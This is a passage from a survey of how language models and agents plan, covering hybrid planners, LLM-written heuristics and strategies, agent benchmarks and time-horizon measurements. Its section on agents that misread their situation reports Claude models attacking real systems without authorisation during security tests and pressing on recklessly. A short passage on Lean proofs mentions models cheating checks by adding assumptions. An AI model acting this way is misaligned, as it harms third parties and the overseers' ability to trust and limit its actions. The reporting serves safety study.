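Warnings in the prompt reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Replacing names, times and places with placeholders, and giving the real values only to the finished program, removed 97% of it. Accuracy didn't fall, which suggests that these systems don't need the model's own attempts at a solution. Amonkar and colleagues tested placeholders only on scheduling and itineraries, where the values are easy to separate from the rules.

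### Locating the weakness

The evidence only partly supports using these results to diagnose why a model fails at planning. The diagnosis would be that a model helped by a checker was bad at verifying its plans, while a model helped by a planner was bad at searching for plans, and any remaining errors come from describing the task wrongly.

Kambhampati and colleagues report direct evidence that GPT-4 was weak at verification. When it criticised its own solutions to problems like map colouring, its results got worse because it rejected correct solutions. Newer models are better at finding errors, as shown by Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 93% on the validation questions in the previous section. But a checker helps a model only if the model can also produce a valid plan within a few attempts. Part of the gain would come from the extra attempts, even if the error messages were useless.

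A gain from using a planner doesn't necessarily mean that the model is weak at search either. In Laule and colleagues' test, the largest gain over the model alone was in Satellite, from 56% to 94%, and Helmert showed that finding a valid plan in Satellite is easy. The model alone solved no tasks with more than 100 objects, because it left out necessary actions or declined to write a plan. The planner seems to have helped mainly by keeping track of many details and writing out long plans without mistakes.

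The evidence for a weakness in modelling is clearer. In Ring and Peg, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 97% of tasks when it wrote the plan directly, but only 40% when it wrote PDDL without a review. It evidently followed the stacking rule when planning, but often left it out of the preconditions in its PDDL.

We know less about how much the best 2026 models gain. Jiang and colleagues paired a planner with an 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained to write PDDL, and compared it with larger models planning alone:

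| System | Logistics | Zenotravel | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 64% | 6% |
| Claude 4.6 | 56% | 98% | 61% |
| GLM-5 | 23% | 76% | 82% |
| Small trained model with a planner | 78% | 99% | 87% |

This comparison favors the small model, which had trained on tasks from Logistics and Zenotravel. Jiang and colleagues also count a translation as successful if the planner finds a plan, even though that plan may not solve the original task. The set-up probably lowered GPT-5.2's score, since its 6% is far below the 53% that o1-preview reached on Mystery Blocksworld in 2024.

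The 360 competition tasks described earlier give a better indication for frontier models. GPT-5 and LAMA did well in different domains, and taking the better of the two in each domain gives a total of 254 solved tasks. A system that ran both and kept any plan that passed the validator would therefore have solved at least 254, about 50 more than either alone and 9 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But competition tasks come with correct PDDL files, while for most real tasks someone has to write them. The near-perfect translations by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 started from a correct domain file and a description that followed it closely.

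## Language models that write search guidance and planning programs

The hybrid systems in the previous section need a language model for every new task, either to translate it or to propose plans. A model can instead write code once for a whole domain, and an ordinary computer can then use that code on any task in it. Katz and colleagues argue in *Planning in the LLM Era* that research is moving from using language models to solve tasks towards using them to build solvers. This takes much less computation when there are many tasks or the plans are long. A model that writes out thousand-step plans has to produce a thousand lines of text for each one, while a program written with a few model calls can print any number of them.

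### Three kinds of code for Blocksworld

The model can write a heuristic for an existing planner, a strategy that solves tasks without any search, or the parts of a new planner. In Blocksworld, these might look like this:

```
HEURISTIC: how far is this state from the goal?
  total = 0
  for each block that the goal puts somewhere:
    if the arm is holding it:      add 1
    else if it is in the wrong place:
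      add 2 * (1 + number of blocks above it)

STRATEGY: return a plan without searching
  move every block onto the table
  for each goal tower, from the bottom up:
    pick up the next block and stack it on the one below

PLANNER: write the rules, then let a standard search use them
  next_states(state):
    if the arm is empty: lift any clear block
    else: put the held block on the table or on any clear block
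  is_goal(state): are all the goal facts true?
```

The heuristic is a shortened version of one that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 wrote. In Sussman's three-block task, it gives the starting state an estimate of 6, the exact number of actions needed. Unstacking C lowers the estimate to 4, and picking up B lowers it only to 5, so the search correctly starts by unstacking C. FF's heuristic, by contrast, ranks picking up B first. Once C is on the table, however, picking up A and picking up B both get an estimate of 3, even though B is the right choice. If the search tries A first, every new state it can reach from there has an estimate of 4, so it goes back to B and finds the six-action plan. The misleading estimate slows the search a little but doesn't make the plan invalid.

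The kinds of code differ in what can go wrong:

| What the model writes | Can the result be an invalid plan? | Can it miss a plan that exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic for a planner that reads the PDDL | No | Not with enough time and memory, unless it rules out a solvable state |
| Strategy that prints a whole plan | Yes | Yes |
| Strategy that a wrapper restricts to legal actions | No | Yes |
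| Rules and goal test for a new planner | Yes, if they are wrong | Yes, if they are wrong |
| Strategy with a formal proof | No, for tasks the proof covers | No, for tasks the proof covers |

A validator can catch the invalid plans cheaply if a correct PDDL description exists.

### Heuristics written in Python

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had a model write 25 heuristics for each of eight competition domains, using the same prompt each time. The prompt contained the domain file, two training tasks, sample heuristics for two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. They ran all 25 heuristics on 99 training tasks, with five minutes per task, and kept the one that solved the most. The test tasks were much larger than the training tasks. The largest Blocksworld test task had 488 blocks, compared with 29 for the largest in training.

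They plugged the chosen heuristics into Pyperplan, a simple planner for teaching. It is written in Python and runs much more slowly than Fast Downward, which is written in C++. Both planners used greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. The table shows how many of 90 test tasks each combination solved within 30 minutes each.

| Domain | FF's heuristic, Pyperplan | DeepSeek R1's heuristic, Pyperplan | FF's heuristic, Fast Downward | Machine-learned heuristic, Fast Downward |
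|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 66 | 27 | 72 |
| Childsnack | 17 | 22 | 25 | 31 |
| Floortile | 10 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 28 | 32 | 34 | 37 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 30 | 36 | 38 |
| Spanner | 30 | 70 | 30 | 73 |
| Transport | 29 | 59 | 41 | 28 |
| Total (of 720) | 243 | 373 | 295 | 371 |

The best of six standard heuristics in Fast Downward solved 324 tasks. R1's heuristics did better despite running in a slower planner, and matched a method that learns from solved tasks in each domain. But they didn't beat the best complete planner, LAMA, which solved 400 of these tasks in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025).

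In Spanner, R1's heuristic avoids FF's mistake of counting used spanners as usable. It assigns a different spanner to each nut and adds a million to the estimate if no spanner is left for a nut. In Floortile and Sokoban, FF's heuristic guided the search better than R1's.

The Spanner code also shows how a heuristic can make a search fail. It assumes that the worker is called "bob", as in the examples, and returns infinity, meaning that the goal can't be reached, if it can't find bob. In a task with a worker named Alice, it would return infinity for every state, and a search that discards such states would find no plan. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in their own planner by replacing infinite estimates with large finite ones, so the search can still reach every state eventually.

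Generating R1's 200 heuristics cost $6.12, or about 77 cents per domain, and took five to seven hours per domain. A much smaller model trained to imitate R1 did poorly. Almost two thirds of its heuristics crashed on every training task, and the ones Corrêa and colleagues selected solved 214 test tasks, fewer than FF's heuristic did.

### Strategies that need no search

In planning research, a generalised plan is a strategy for a whole domain. In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to write generalised plans as Python programs. They gave it a domain file and two small tasks, told it that a simple strategy without search existed, and asked it to describe that strategy before writing the code. They then ran the program on training tasks and let GPT-4 correct errors up to four times.

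Averaged over ten attempts, GPT-4's programs solved all the test tasks in one of seven domains and 80–90% in three others. Most programs solved either every test task or none. In Spanner, where the average was 10%, GPT-4 repeatedly failed to account for the one-way corridor. In a version of Miconic with several buildings, its programs solved only 1% of the tasks. Its usual strategy was to sweep each elevator up and down, which required putting the floors in order, and the code for that often failed. Carrying one passenger at a time would have been easier to program.

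A program based on a wrong strategy will be wrong however well the model writes it. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (Stein, Hodel and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests the strategy before the model writes any code. The model writes the strategy as pseudocode and follows it to produce plans for six small tasks, and VAL checks the plans. In Logistics, this test revealed that one strategy omitted the step of unloading packages from the truck before loading them onto an airplane. The model then writes up to 21 versions of the program, including corrected versions, and the system keeps the one that does best on the six tasks.

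With DeepSeek-V3.2, the programs solved an average of 82% of test tasks across 17 domains, compared with 68% for a reimplementation of Silver and colleagues' method. In 14 domains, at least one of three runs produced a program that solved every test task. The researchers read these programs and concluded that each would solve any task the domain's official generator can produce, whatever the task's size. Generating programs for all 17 domains used almost 15 million tokens and cost about $5.50.

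Greedy search with FF's heuristic still solved more tasks than the programs did, reaching 98% with half an hour per task. The programs solved more only in Spanner. But they were faster on 97% of the tasks that both solved, and their plans were only about 10% longer on average.

Chen and colleagues use a program that chooses one action at a time. If the program chooses an illegal action, their system takes a random legal one instead. The system returns a plan only once it reaches the goal, so the plan is always valid, but it may never reach the goal. For each of ten competition domains, they generated ten programs with each of three models (DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Gemini Flash) and kept the best.

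These programs solved 563 of 900 test tasks, slightly more than LAMA's 557. They solved every task in six domains but none in Floortile or Sokoban. When the system could also use search in domains where the program had done badly in training, the total rose to 630. But in Transport, some plans were up to 100 times worse than LAMA's, and the code sometimes picked random actions that undid earlier ones.

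### Planners whose rules come from the model

All the heuristics and strategies above start from a PDDL file. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) instead had the model write the rules as two functions, one that lists the possible next states and one that recognises the goal. A standard search algorithm using this code solved every task in four sets of search problems, and the method needed only a few model calls.

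That version needed a person to help correct the code. *Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues, 2025) replaced the person with automatic tests of each function, and models of various sizes still reached 100% accuracy. The tests matter because the search uses the code without checking that it describes the problem correctly, just as a planner does with its PDDL file. If `next_states` lets the arm pick up a block from the middle of a tower, the search may return a plan that includes this illegal move.

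These searches had no heuristic, which limited them to small tasks. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) adds one for tasks with numerical quantities. It describes the tasks in Rust, a general-purpose programming language, so it can also handle some tasks that are hard to write in PDDL. The system often matched the best numeric planners.

For practical problems, someone first has to decide what counts as a state. A person chose the state representation for the original experiments, and Katz and colleagues point out that current models struggle to work out which features of a new environment matter. An agent may also have to call an online service to find out whether an action is possible. Katz and colleagues think generated strategies have an advantage here, because ordinary code can request information partway through and then decide what to do next.

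### Strategies with computer-checked proofs

Passing tests, however many, can't show that a strategy works for every task, and reading each program by hand takes an expert's time. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write both the strategy and a proof that it always works, using Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The theorem states that for every valid starting state and goal, the program returns a plan that can be carried out and reaches the goal.

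The model proved this for 12 of 13 standard domains. In seven of them, it wrote a complete proof in two to four calls. For the others, it replied that the proof was too complex to write at once, so the researchers asked for an outline and had it fill in and correct the pieces. This worked for five more domains, including Blocksworld and Spanner, using 11 to 45 calls each. Each proved strategy took 9 to 54 minutes in total. The exception was Transport, where the program solved all the easy and medium competition tasks but the model couldn't complete a proof.

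A model might also get a proof accepted by cheating, for example by adding an assumption that makes the theorem easier. So the researchers checked that the final theorem matched the original exactly and that its proof used no extra axioms, and they rejected code that redefined Lean's notation.

The researchers defined the valid tasks themselves. In Spanner, for example, the corridor must have no loops and there must be at least as many spanners as nuts. The researchers also supplied facts that remain true throughout a task, and they started from the earlier study's strategies, which they checked and revised where necessary. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can implement a strategy and show that it works, but weaker evidence that it can invent one. The guarantee doesn't cover tasks outside the definition, such as a Spanner task with too few spanners, and it doesn't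 limit the length of the plans.

### Method and execution

If a model can't write out a thousand steps correctly but can write a program that does, it has a method but can't carry it out reliably. The Tower of Hanoi program suggested this for one famous puzzle, and the Blocksworld results extend it to much more varied tasks. GPT-5 solved 21 of 45 large Blocksworld tasks by writing out the plans itself. The best program that Chen and colleagues obtained from DeepSeek R1 and the two Gemini Flash models solved all 90 of their tasks, which were of similar size. Those models were generally weaker than GPT-5, so GPT-5 is unlikely to have failed because it didn't know how to stack blocks.

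Chen and colleagues picked the best of 30 programs, so their result shows only that these models can sometimes write a correct method. But the selection used just ten small tasks, and an agent that can run code could test its own programs in the same way.

A model that fails to write a good program may still be able to plan. In Childsnack, DeepSeek R1 solved 33 of 45 tasks by writing plans directly, but search guided by a heuristic it wrote solved only 22 of 90. Chen and colleagues' best strategy for that domain, chosen from all three models' programs, solved 11 of 90. Making sandwiches for the children with allergies first is easy to describe, but it was apparently harder for these models to code than to carry out.

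Sokoban probably has no fast general strategy, because it is PSPACE-complete. A program can still solve Sokoban puzzles by searching, but then the computer does the hard part instead of the language model. Search guided by R1's heuristic solved 30 Sokoban tasks, only six more than unguided search. Successful code in domains like this is therefore little evidence that a model can search well by itself.

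### Remembered solutions and disguised domains

Most of these domains have been public for decades, so a model might remember a solution instead of working one out. Silver and colleagues invented a domain called Heavy to reduce this concern. The task is to stack items in a box so that each one rests on something heavier, and the input says only which item in each pair is heavier. GPT-4's programs solved 60% of the test tasks, or all of them when it didn't have to summarise the domain first. It can't have seen this domain in training, but the solution amounts to sorting the items by weight, which is one of the most familiar routines in programming. GPT-4 recognised that a known method fitted a new problem. It didn't have to invent a method. (Heavy has been public since 2023, so the test is also less informative for later models.)

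The effect of changing a domain's names depends on whether the new names make sense. Without meaningful names, GPT-4's programs solved at most 11% of tasks in any of Silver and colleagues' domains. Stein and colleagues compared meaningless names with "costumes", which give a domain a new but sensible story. In Ferry, for instance, the ferry carrying cars becomes a squirrel carrying nuts between trees. GPT-4o's programs solved 76% of tasks on average with either the original names or costumes, but 35% with meaningless names. GPT-4o relied on the names making sense, but it clearly wasn't just recalling programs it associated with the original names.

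Chen and colleagues found less dependence on names. When symbols such as "p2" and "o1" replaced all the words, their strategies still solved every task in Ferry, Miconic and Spanner but got much worse in Blocksworld and Satellite. The generated heuristics improved noticeably in three domains and got worse in two. Chen and colleagues can't explain the improvements and say more experiments are needed.

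As with the renamed competition tasks, a model might still recognise a disguised domain by its structure. None of these studies of strategies used unpublished domains whose solutions aren't standard routines. Whether a model remembered its program or devised it hardly matters for predicting what an agent can do with familiar problems, because a remembered program moves 488 blocks just as well as an original one. It matters for problems with no solution in the training data, where the model would have to find the method itself.

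## How agents plan in realistic tasks and deployments

Most of the tests described so far gave the solver a complete description of its problem. An agent at work usually starts with much less information. Suppose a company asks an agent to update the software on its web server before six o'clock. The agent doesn't know what is on the server until it looks. Nobody has listed the possible actions, and a command might work, fail or only partly work. But the agent can see what each command did and change its plan.

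### Preconditions that nobody listed

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes discussed the frame problem, which is the difficulty of telling a computer everything an action leaves unchanged. To prove that one person could phone another, they had to assume that people who own a telephone still own it after looking up a number. With many facts and actions, the number of such assumptions becomes enormous. STRIPS avoids stating them by treating every fact that isn't on an action's add or delete list as unchanged. This rule is safe in Blocksworld, but an update on a real server might silently reset a setting that isn't on either list, and the agent would then be wrong about the server's state.

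The qualification problem, as McCarthy later named it, is the difficulty of listing everything that could stop an action from working. A plan to phone someone, for example, could fail because the page with the number is missing from the phone book or because the phone system is out of order. A programmer can add a precondition for each of these obstacles, but can always think of another obstacle.

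The server update might require enough free disk space. If a PDDL file doesn't list this precondition, the plan can fail halfway through. An agent can recover without having foreseen the problem by reading the error message, deleting some old files and trying again. Other missing preconditions produce no error. If nobody has made a backup, the update may appear to succeed, and nobody notices the mistake until someone needs the old data.

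### Acting one step at a time in a simulator

Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, tested whether observing the result of each action helps a model solve classical planning tasks. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, 102 Blocksworld competition tasks, with three minutes for each. In one condition, the model wrote whole plans, and if a validator rejected a plan, the model had to start again without learning what was wrong. In the other, the model called a simulator that carried out one action at a time and returned the new state. The model could also ask for a list of legal actions or go back to the start.

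LAMA solved 87 tasks, the model with the simulator 68, and the model writing whole plans 65. The three-task difference between the last two could easily be chance, since the researchers ran each task only once. The model with the simulator used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved task as the model writing whole plans. The comparison was also harder on the model with the simulator than it sounds, because the model writing whole plans could retry until time ran out and typically made 15 attempts at the tasks it failed.

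Göbel and colleagues suggest that the feedback helped so little because it didn't measure progress. The simulator reported whether an action was legal and whether the goal had been reached, but not whether the model was getting closer to it. The model had to estimate that itself, sometimes badly. It gave up on six tasks as impossible, although it solved four of them when it wrote whole plans. A programming agent gets more useful feedback, because a failing test often points to the fault. Adding an estimate of the distance to the goal would test this explanation, but the researchers haven't tried it.

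Earlier results fit the explanation fairly well. o1-preview solved far more of the larger Blocksworld tasks when feedback from a checker identified the wrong step in its complete plan. With that feedback, the model can keep the parts that work.

Agents also have to use the feedback available to them. The agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested did worse when they acted step by step than when they planned in advance. When acting step by step, they had to ask to see the current state, and they did so before only 7% of their actions. In 58% of the runs in which they acted at all, they never asked, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. Göbel and colleagues' simulator returned the state automatically and didn't end the run after an illegal action, which may be why acting step by step didn't make agents do worse there. But the two studies also used different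 models, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately chose ones without reasoning training.

On tasks that every system solved, Claude Haiku's plans were mostly shorter than LAMA's, even when LAMA spent its remaining time improving its plan. Göbel and colleagues see this as a sign that the model was reproducing solutions from its training data. But the model may instead have used a good method, since moving each block straight to its final position whenever possible also gives short plans.

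### Looking ahead before acting

If an early mistake is hard to undo, an agent sees its effects too late. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, studied this with questions that an agent answers by following links through a network of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. They compared four ways of choosing the next link and built traps, which are links that look promising but lead away from the answer.

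| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error | Correct answers on the hardest question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the link that looks best now | 56% | 5% | 60% |
| Keep several routes with the best scores so far | 72% | 11% | 63% |
| Look a few links ahead | 24% | 22% | 67% |
| FLARE | 18% | 30% | 72% |

FLARE, the researchers' own method, explores possible routes three steps ahead and has a language model compare where they lead. It uses the comparisons to re-evaluate the first step, takes that step, and plans again. Simply keeping more routes open didn't prevent the early mistakes, because the agent still ranked routes by how good each step looked at the time. The differences between the methods disappeared when the researchers forced each one to start with the right link.

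Picking up B first in Sussman's task is the same kind of trap, because FF's heuristic rates it as the better move. Wang and colleagues also prove that any agent that chooses by a fixed score for each step can do arbitrarily badly in some environment.

This proof supports a narrower claim than the title. The researchers use "reasoning" to mean choosing each step by how good it looks locally, but a reasoning model can think through the consequences before it acts. In their own tests in a simulated household, a simple agent that alternated between thoughts and actions completed 61% of tasks. Adding FLARE raised this to 78%, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77% without any explicit search.

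Looking ahead also requires a way to predict what actions will do. An agent can follow links through a network of facts without changing anything, but it can't try three commands on a company's server and then undo them. It could test them on a copy of the server or learn what effects to expect. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent extracts facts from its previous attempts, filters them by how well they predict what happens, and uses them to estimate the results of its next actions.

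### Trips and shopping with hidden constraints

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can gather information and plan with it. In the travel tasks, the agent has to write a minute-by-minute itinerary for several days within a budget. In the shopping tasks, it has to find the best basket of products, where a more expensive item may lower the total by making a coupon valid. The agent has to look up prices, opening hours and stock in databases, and may make up to 400 tool calls per task. GPT-5.2 made about 224 for each trip.

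| Model | Travel, with partial credit | Travel, fully correct | Shopping, fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 86% | 35% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 42% | 0.4% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning | 75% | 23% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 without reasoning | 63% | 7% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 42% | 0.7% | 46% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest average of all the models, at 44.6%. These results are from January 2026, so they don't include the stronger models released later that year.

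The gap between partial credit and full success comes partly from the scoring. An itinerary counts as fully correct only if it passes eight groups of feasibility checks and meets all of the user's own requirements. GPT-5.2 passed 88.5% of the groups and met the user's requirements 83.3% of the time. If these results were independent of each other, about 31% of its itineraries would be fully correct, close to the actual 35%. The low score alone therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.2 can't plan a trip as a whole. Another language model converted each itinerary into a standard format before scoring, so some of the errors may not be GPT-5.2's.

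In 80 failed trip plans by Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning, the researchers counted 101 cases where parts of a plan didn't fit together, such as overlapping activities, and 86 violations of conditions the user hadn't mentioned, such as planning a flight for four people when only two seats were left. The second kind of mistake is a small version of the qualification problem. Here the missing condition was in a database, so feedback could have helped if the agent had looked it up and taken it into account.

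### How long a task can agents complete?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures agents on tasks with less artificial rules, mostly in software. It first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it then fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. In its basic form, the curve is

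$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the section on planning skills, $t$ is the human time for a task, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the human time at which the agent has an even chance of success. It isn't the time for which the agent itself works, and an agent with a horizon of 12 hours may still fail at many shorter tasks.

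*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved nearly everything in the test set. METR had few very long tasks, and it had only guessed how long a person would take on many of them. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

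METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

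The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

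Equal steps on the scale also don't represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In a note on limitations, METR (2026) adds that improving on very hard tasks may *lower* an agent's estimate for the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

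The time a task takes a person doesn't measure planning directly, because a week of work might consist of many small steps in an obvious order or depend on one difficult decision at the start. METR's November update included some tasks that rely more on judgment, and agents did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

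### Porting Bun in 11 days

Individual projects can be much longer than METR's tasks. Jarred Sumner began writing Bun, a widely used toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, in 2021 in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents, supervised by one engineer, moved about 535,000 lines of it to Rust, another language, in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. The new version passed Bun's existing tests on all platforms, according to an announcement by Sumner quoted on bubbles.town.

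This is strong evidence that agents can carry out an enormous project, but a port has unusual advantages. The old program served as a detailed specification for the new one, and its tests worked much like a validator, although they covered only behaviour that someone had thought to test. Sumner also kept the same architecture and data structures, so people had already made many of the hardest design decisions over the previous five years.

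The agents didn't organise themselves from a single request either. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, a commentary on Sumner's post, Willison (2026) mentions trial runs, custom workflows and adversarial review, in which agents look for faults in each other's work. The finished program doesn't show how much of the success came from this structure, from the tests or from the model's own planning. Finding out would require repeating the port without the tests, or with only a one-line instruction. Publicised projects are also a biased sample, because people are less likely to write about failed attempts.

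### Agents that misread their situation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The tests asked each model to find a piece of hidden information on a practice machine. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake connected the models to the real internet. They worked for 10 to 34 hours per run and got around many obstacles.

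In planning terms, the models had a false starting state, like the PDDL file that wrongly listed the vaccine van's cooler as on. The prompts also left out a precondition, since none of them said which systems the models were allowed to attack. Skilful planning makes such gaps more dangerous, because a less capable agent would probably have got stuck before doing any harm.

A false belief only partly explains the incidents, though. Anthropic's first report, in July, attributed them mainly to the models' belief that everything was simulated. The September assessment withdrew that account and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, but other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when researchers showed them the same observations one at a time, without the earlier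 context. Clearer evidence hardly changed what Mythos 5 did until the proof was unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the test. It was much less likely to go ahead with the attack when there were hints that nobody had authorised it. An internal research model stopped after identifying the systems as real, but it continued in most reruns.

The models received plenty of feedback from the environment in all these cases, so the problem was how they used it. Anthropic has since built a similar exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits, so the right response is to recognise that the task is impossible and stop. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Some of these failures may reflect poor judgment of what is possible, but Anthropic also found recklessness, a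 willingness to continue even when that could cause harm, which a planning benchmark wouldn't detect.

### Do planning scores predict success in long tasks?

No published study seems to have compared the same models on competition planning tasks and on METR's tasks. The limited evidence suggests that planning scores are a weak guide to performance on other tasks. GPT-5 solved more of the 360 competition tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro and also scored higher on DeepPlanning (32% against 17%). But GPT-5.2, which had the best DeepPlanning score, did very badly on Mystery Blocksworld, probably in part because of how that test was set up. Even within DeepPlanning, Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better than GPT-5 at shopping but almost never produced a correct travel plan.

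Planning scores and time horizons are probably only loosely connected. A coding agent can succeed with a poor initial plan if tests reveal its mistakes and it can undo them. An agent that plans perfectly from a complete description may still fail when it has to find information itself, such as the time of the last train. Newer models also tend to be better at almost everything, so planning scores and time horizons could rise together even if neither depended on the other.

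A more useful comparison would test many models of similar general ability on both kinds of task. If the models with higher planning scores also completed more long projects, the scores would provide information that general ability doesn't. The difference in completion rates should be largest in tasks where mistakes are hard to reverse, because an agent can't rely on trial and error in them.

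## What a planner adds to an agent's pursuit of goals

To finish a long project, an agent has to be able to plan, use that ability fully, and keep working towards the same goal. A system can have some of these without the others. The planner LAMA searches as hard as its time and memory limits allow, but it has a goal only while processing a file that contains one. A chatbot might be able to compare twenty flights but stop after three. An agent with a lasting goal would return to it after an interruption without anyone repeating the instruction.

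A planner directly improves only an agent's ability to plan. How much this changes what the agent achieves depends on whether the agent uses the planner and what it is trying to do.

### How fully models use their abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They test a model on each part of a task separately and calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it did every part equally well there. They then compare this with its actual result:

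$$GD = \frac{R_{actual} - R_{random}}{R_{full} - R_{random}}$$

The $R$ terms are the average scores that the model gets, that random choices get, and that the model would get if it fully used its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16.4 cm. The model gains 1.4 cm over random choices out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.7. A model with poor measuring skill can still have a goal-directedness of 1 if it fully uses the skill it has.

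The experiments used a version of Blocksworld with three to five blocks of different heights. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading was noisy. In one task it had to build the tallest two-block tower, and in another it had to divide blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third it also had to build the two nearly equal towers, while some of its actions failed at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted it. The last task combined all of this.

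Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but started building anyway.

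The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement didn't close the gap. Longer text wasn't the main cause of the gap either, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

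A low score could reflect something other than low effort. The method assumes that the model knows how to combine the parts, but the models needed a hint that their first arrangement of the blocks might not be the best. Developers may also have trained the models to give short answers, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The study left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies, so we don't know whether current agents have the same weakness.

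In the formula, giving an agent a planner raises $R_{full}$, because the agent could now do better. If the agent ignores the planner, its behaviour stays the same but its goal-directedness falls. If it uses the planner, the search no longer depends on the model's effort, though the model still has to measure the blocks properly before describing them to the planner.

### Mistaken beliefs and useless keys

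An agent may also pursue its goal consistently but misunderstand its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it navigated small mazes. They trained probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the maze from its hidden states. The maps were imprecise, but they usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions.

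On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the matches may be coincidences, since more than one direction is often correct in an open maze. Simple edits to the hidden states didn't reliably change the model's behavior, so the study doesn't show that the model uses this map to choose its moves.

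In another test, the agent needed a key to get through a locked door, and it collected the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. An optimal planner would never make a detour for a key it didn't need. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games.

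### Goals that last as long as the prompt

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied how a language model keeps to a goal while it writes code. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of two to four small programming tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads (the components that gather information from earlier text) whose combined output indicated which task the model would do next. The researchers could turn this output into a correct description of the task more than 90% of the time, three tokens before the model started it.

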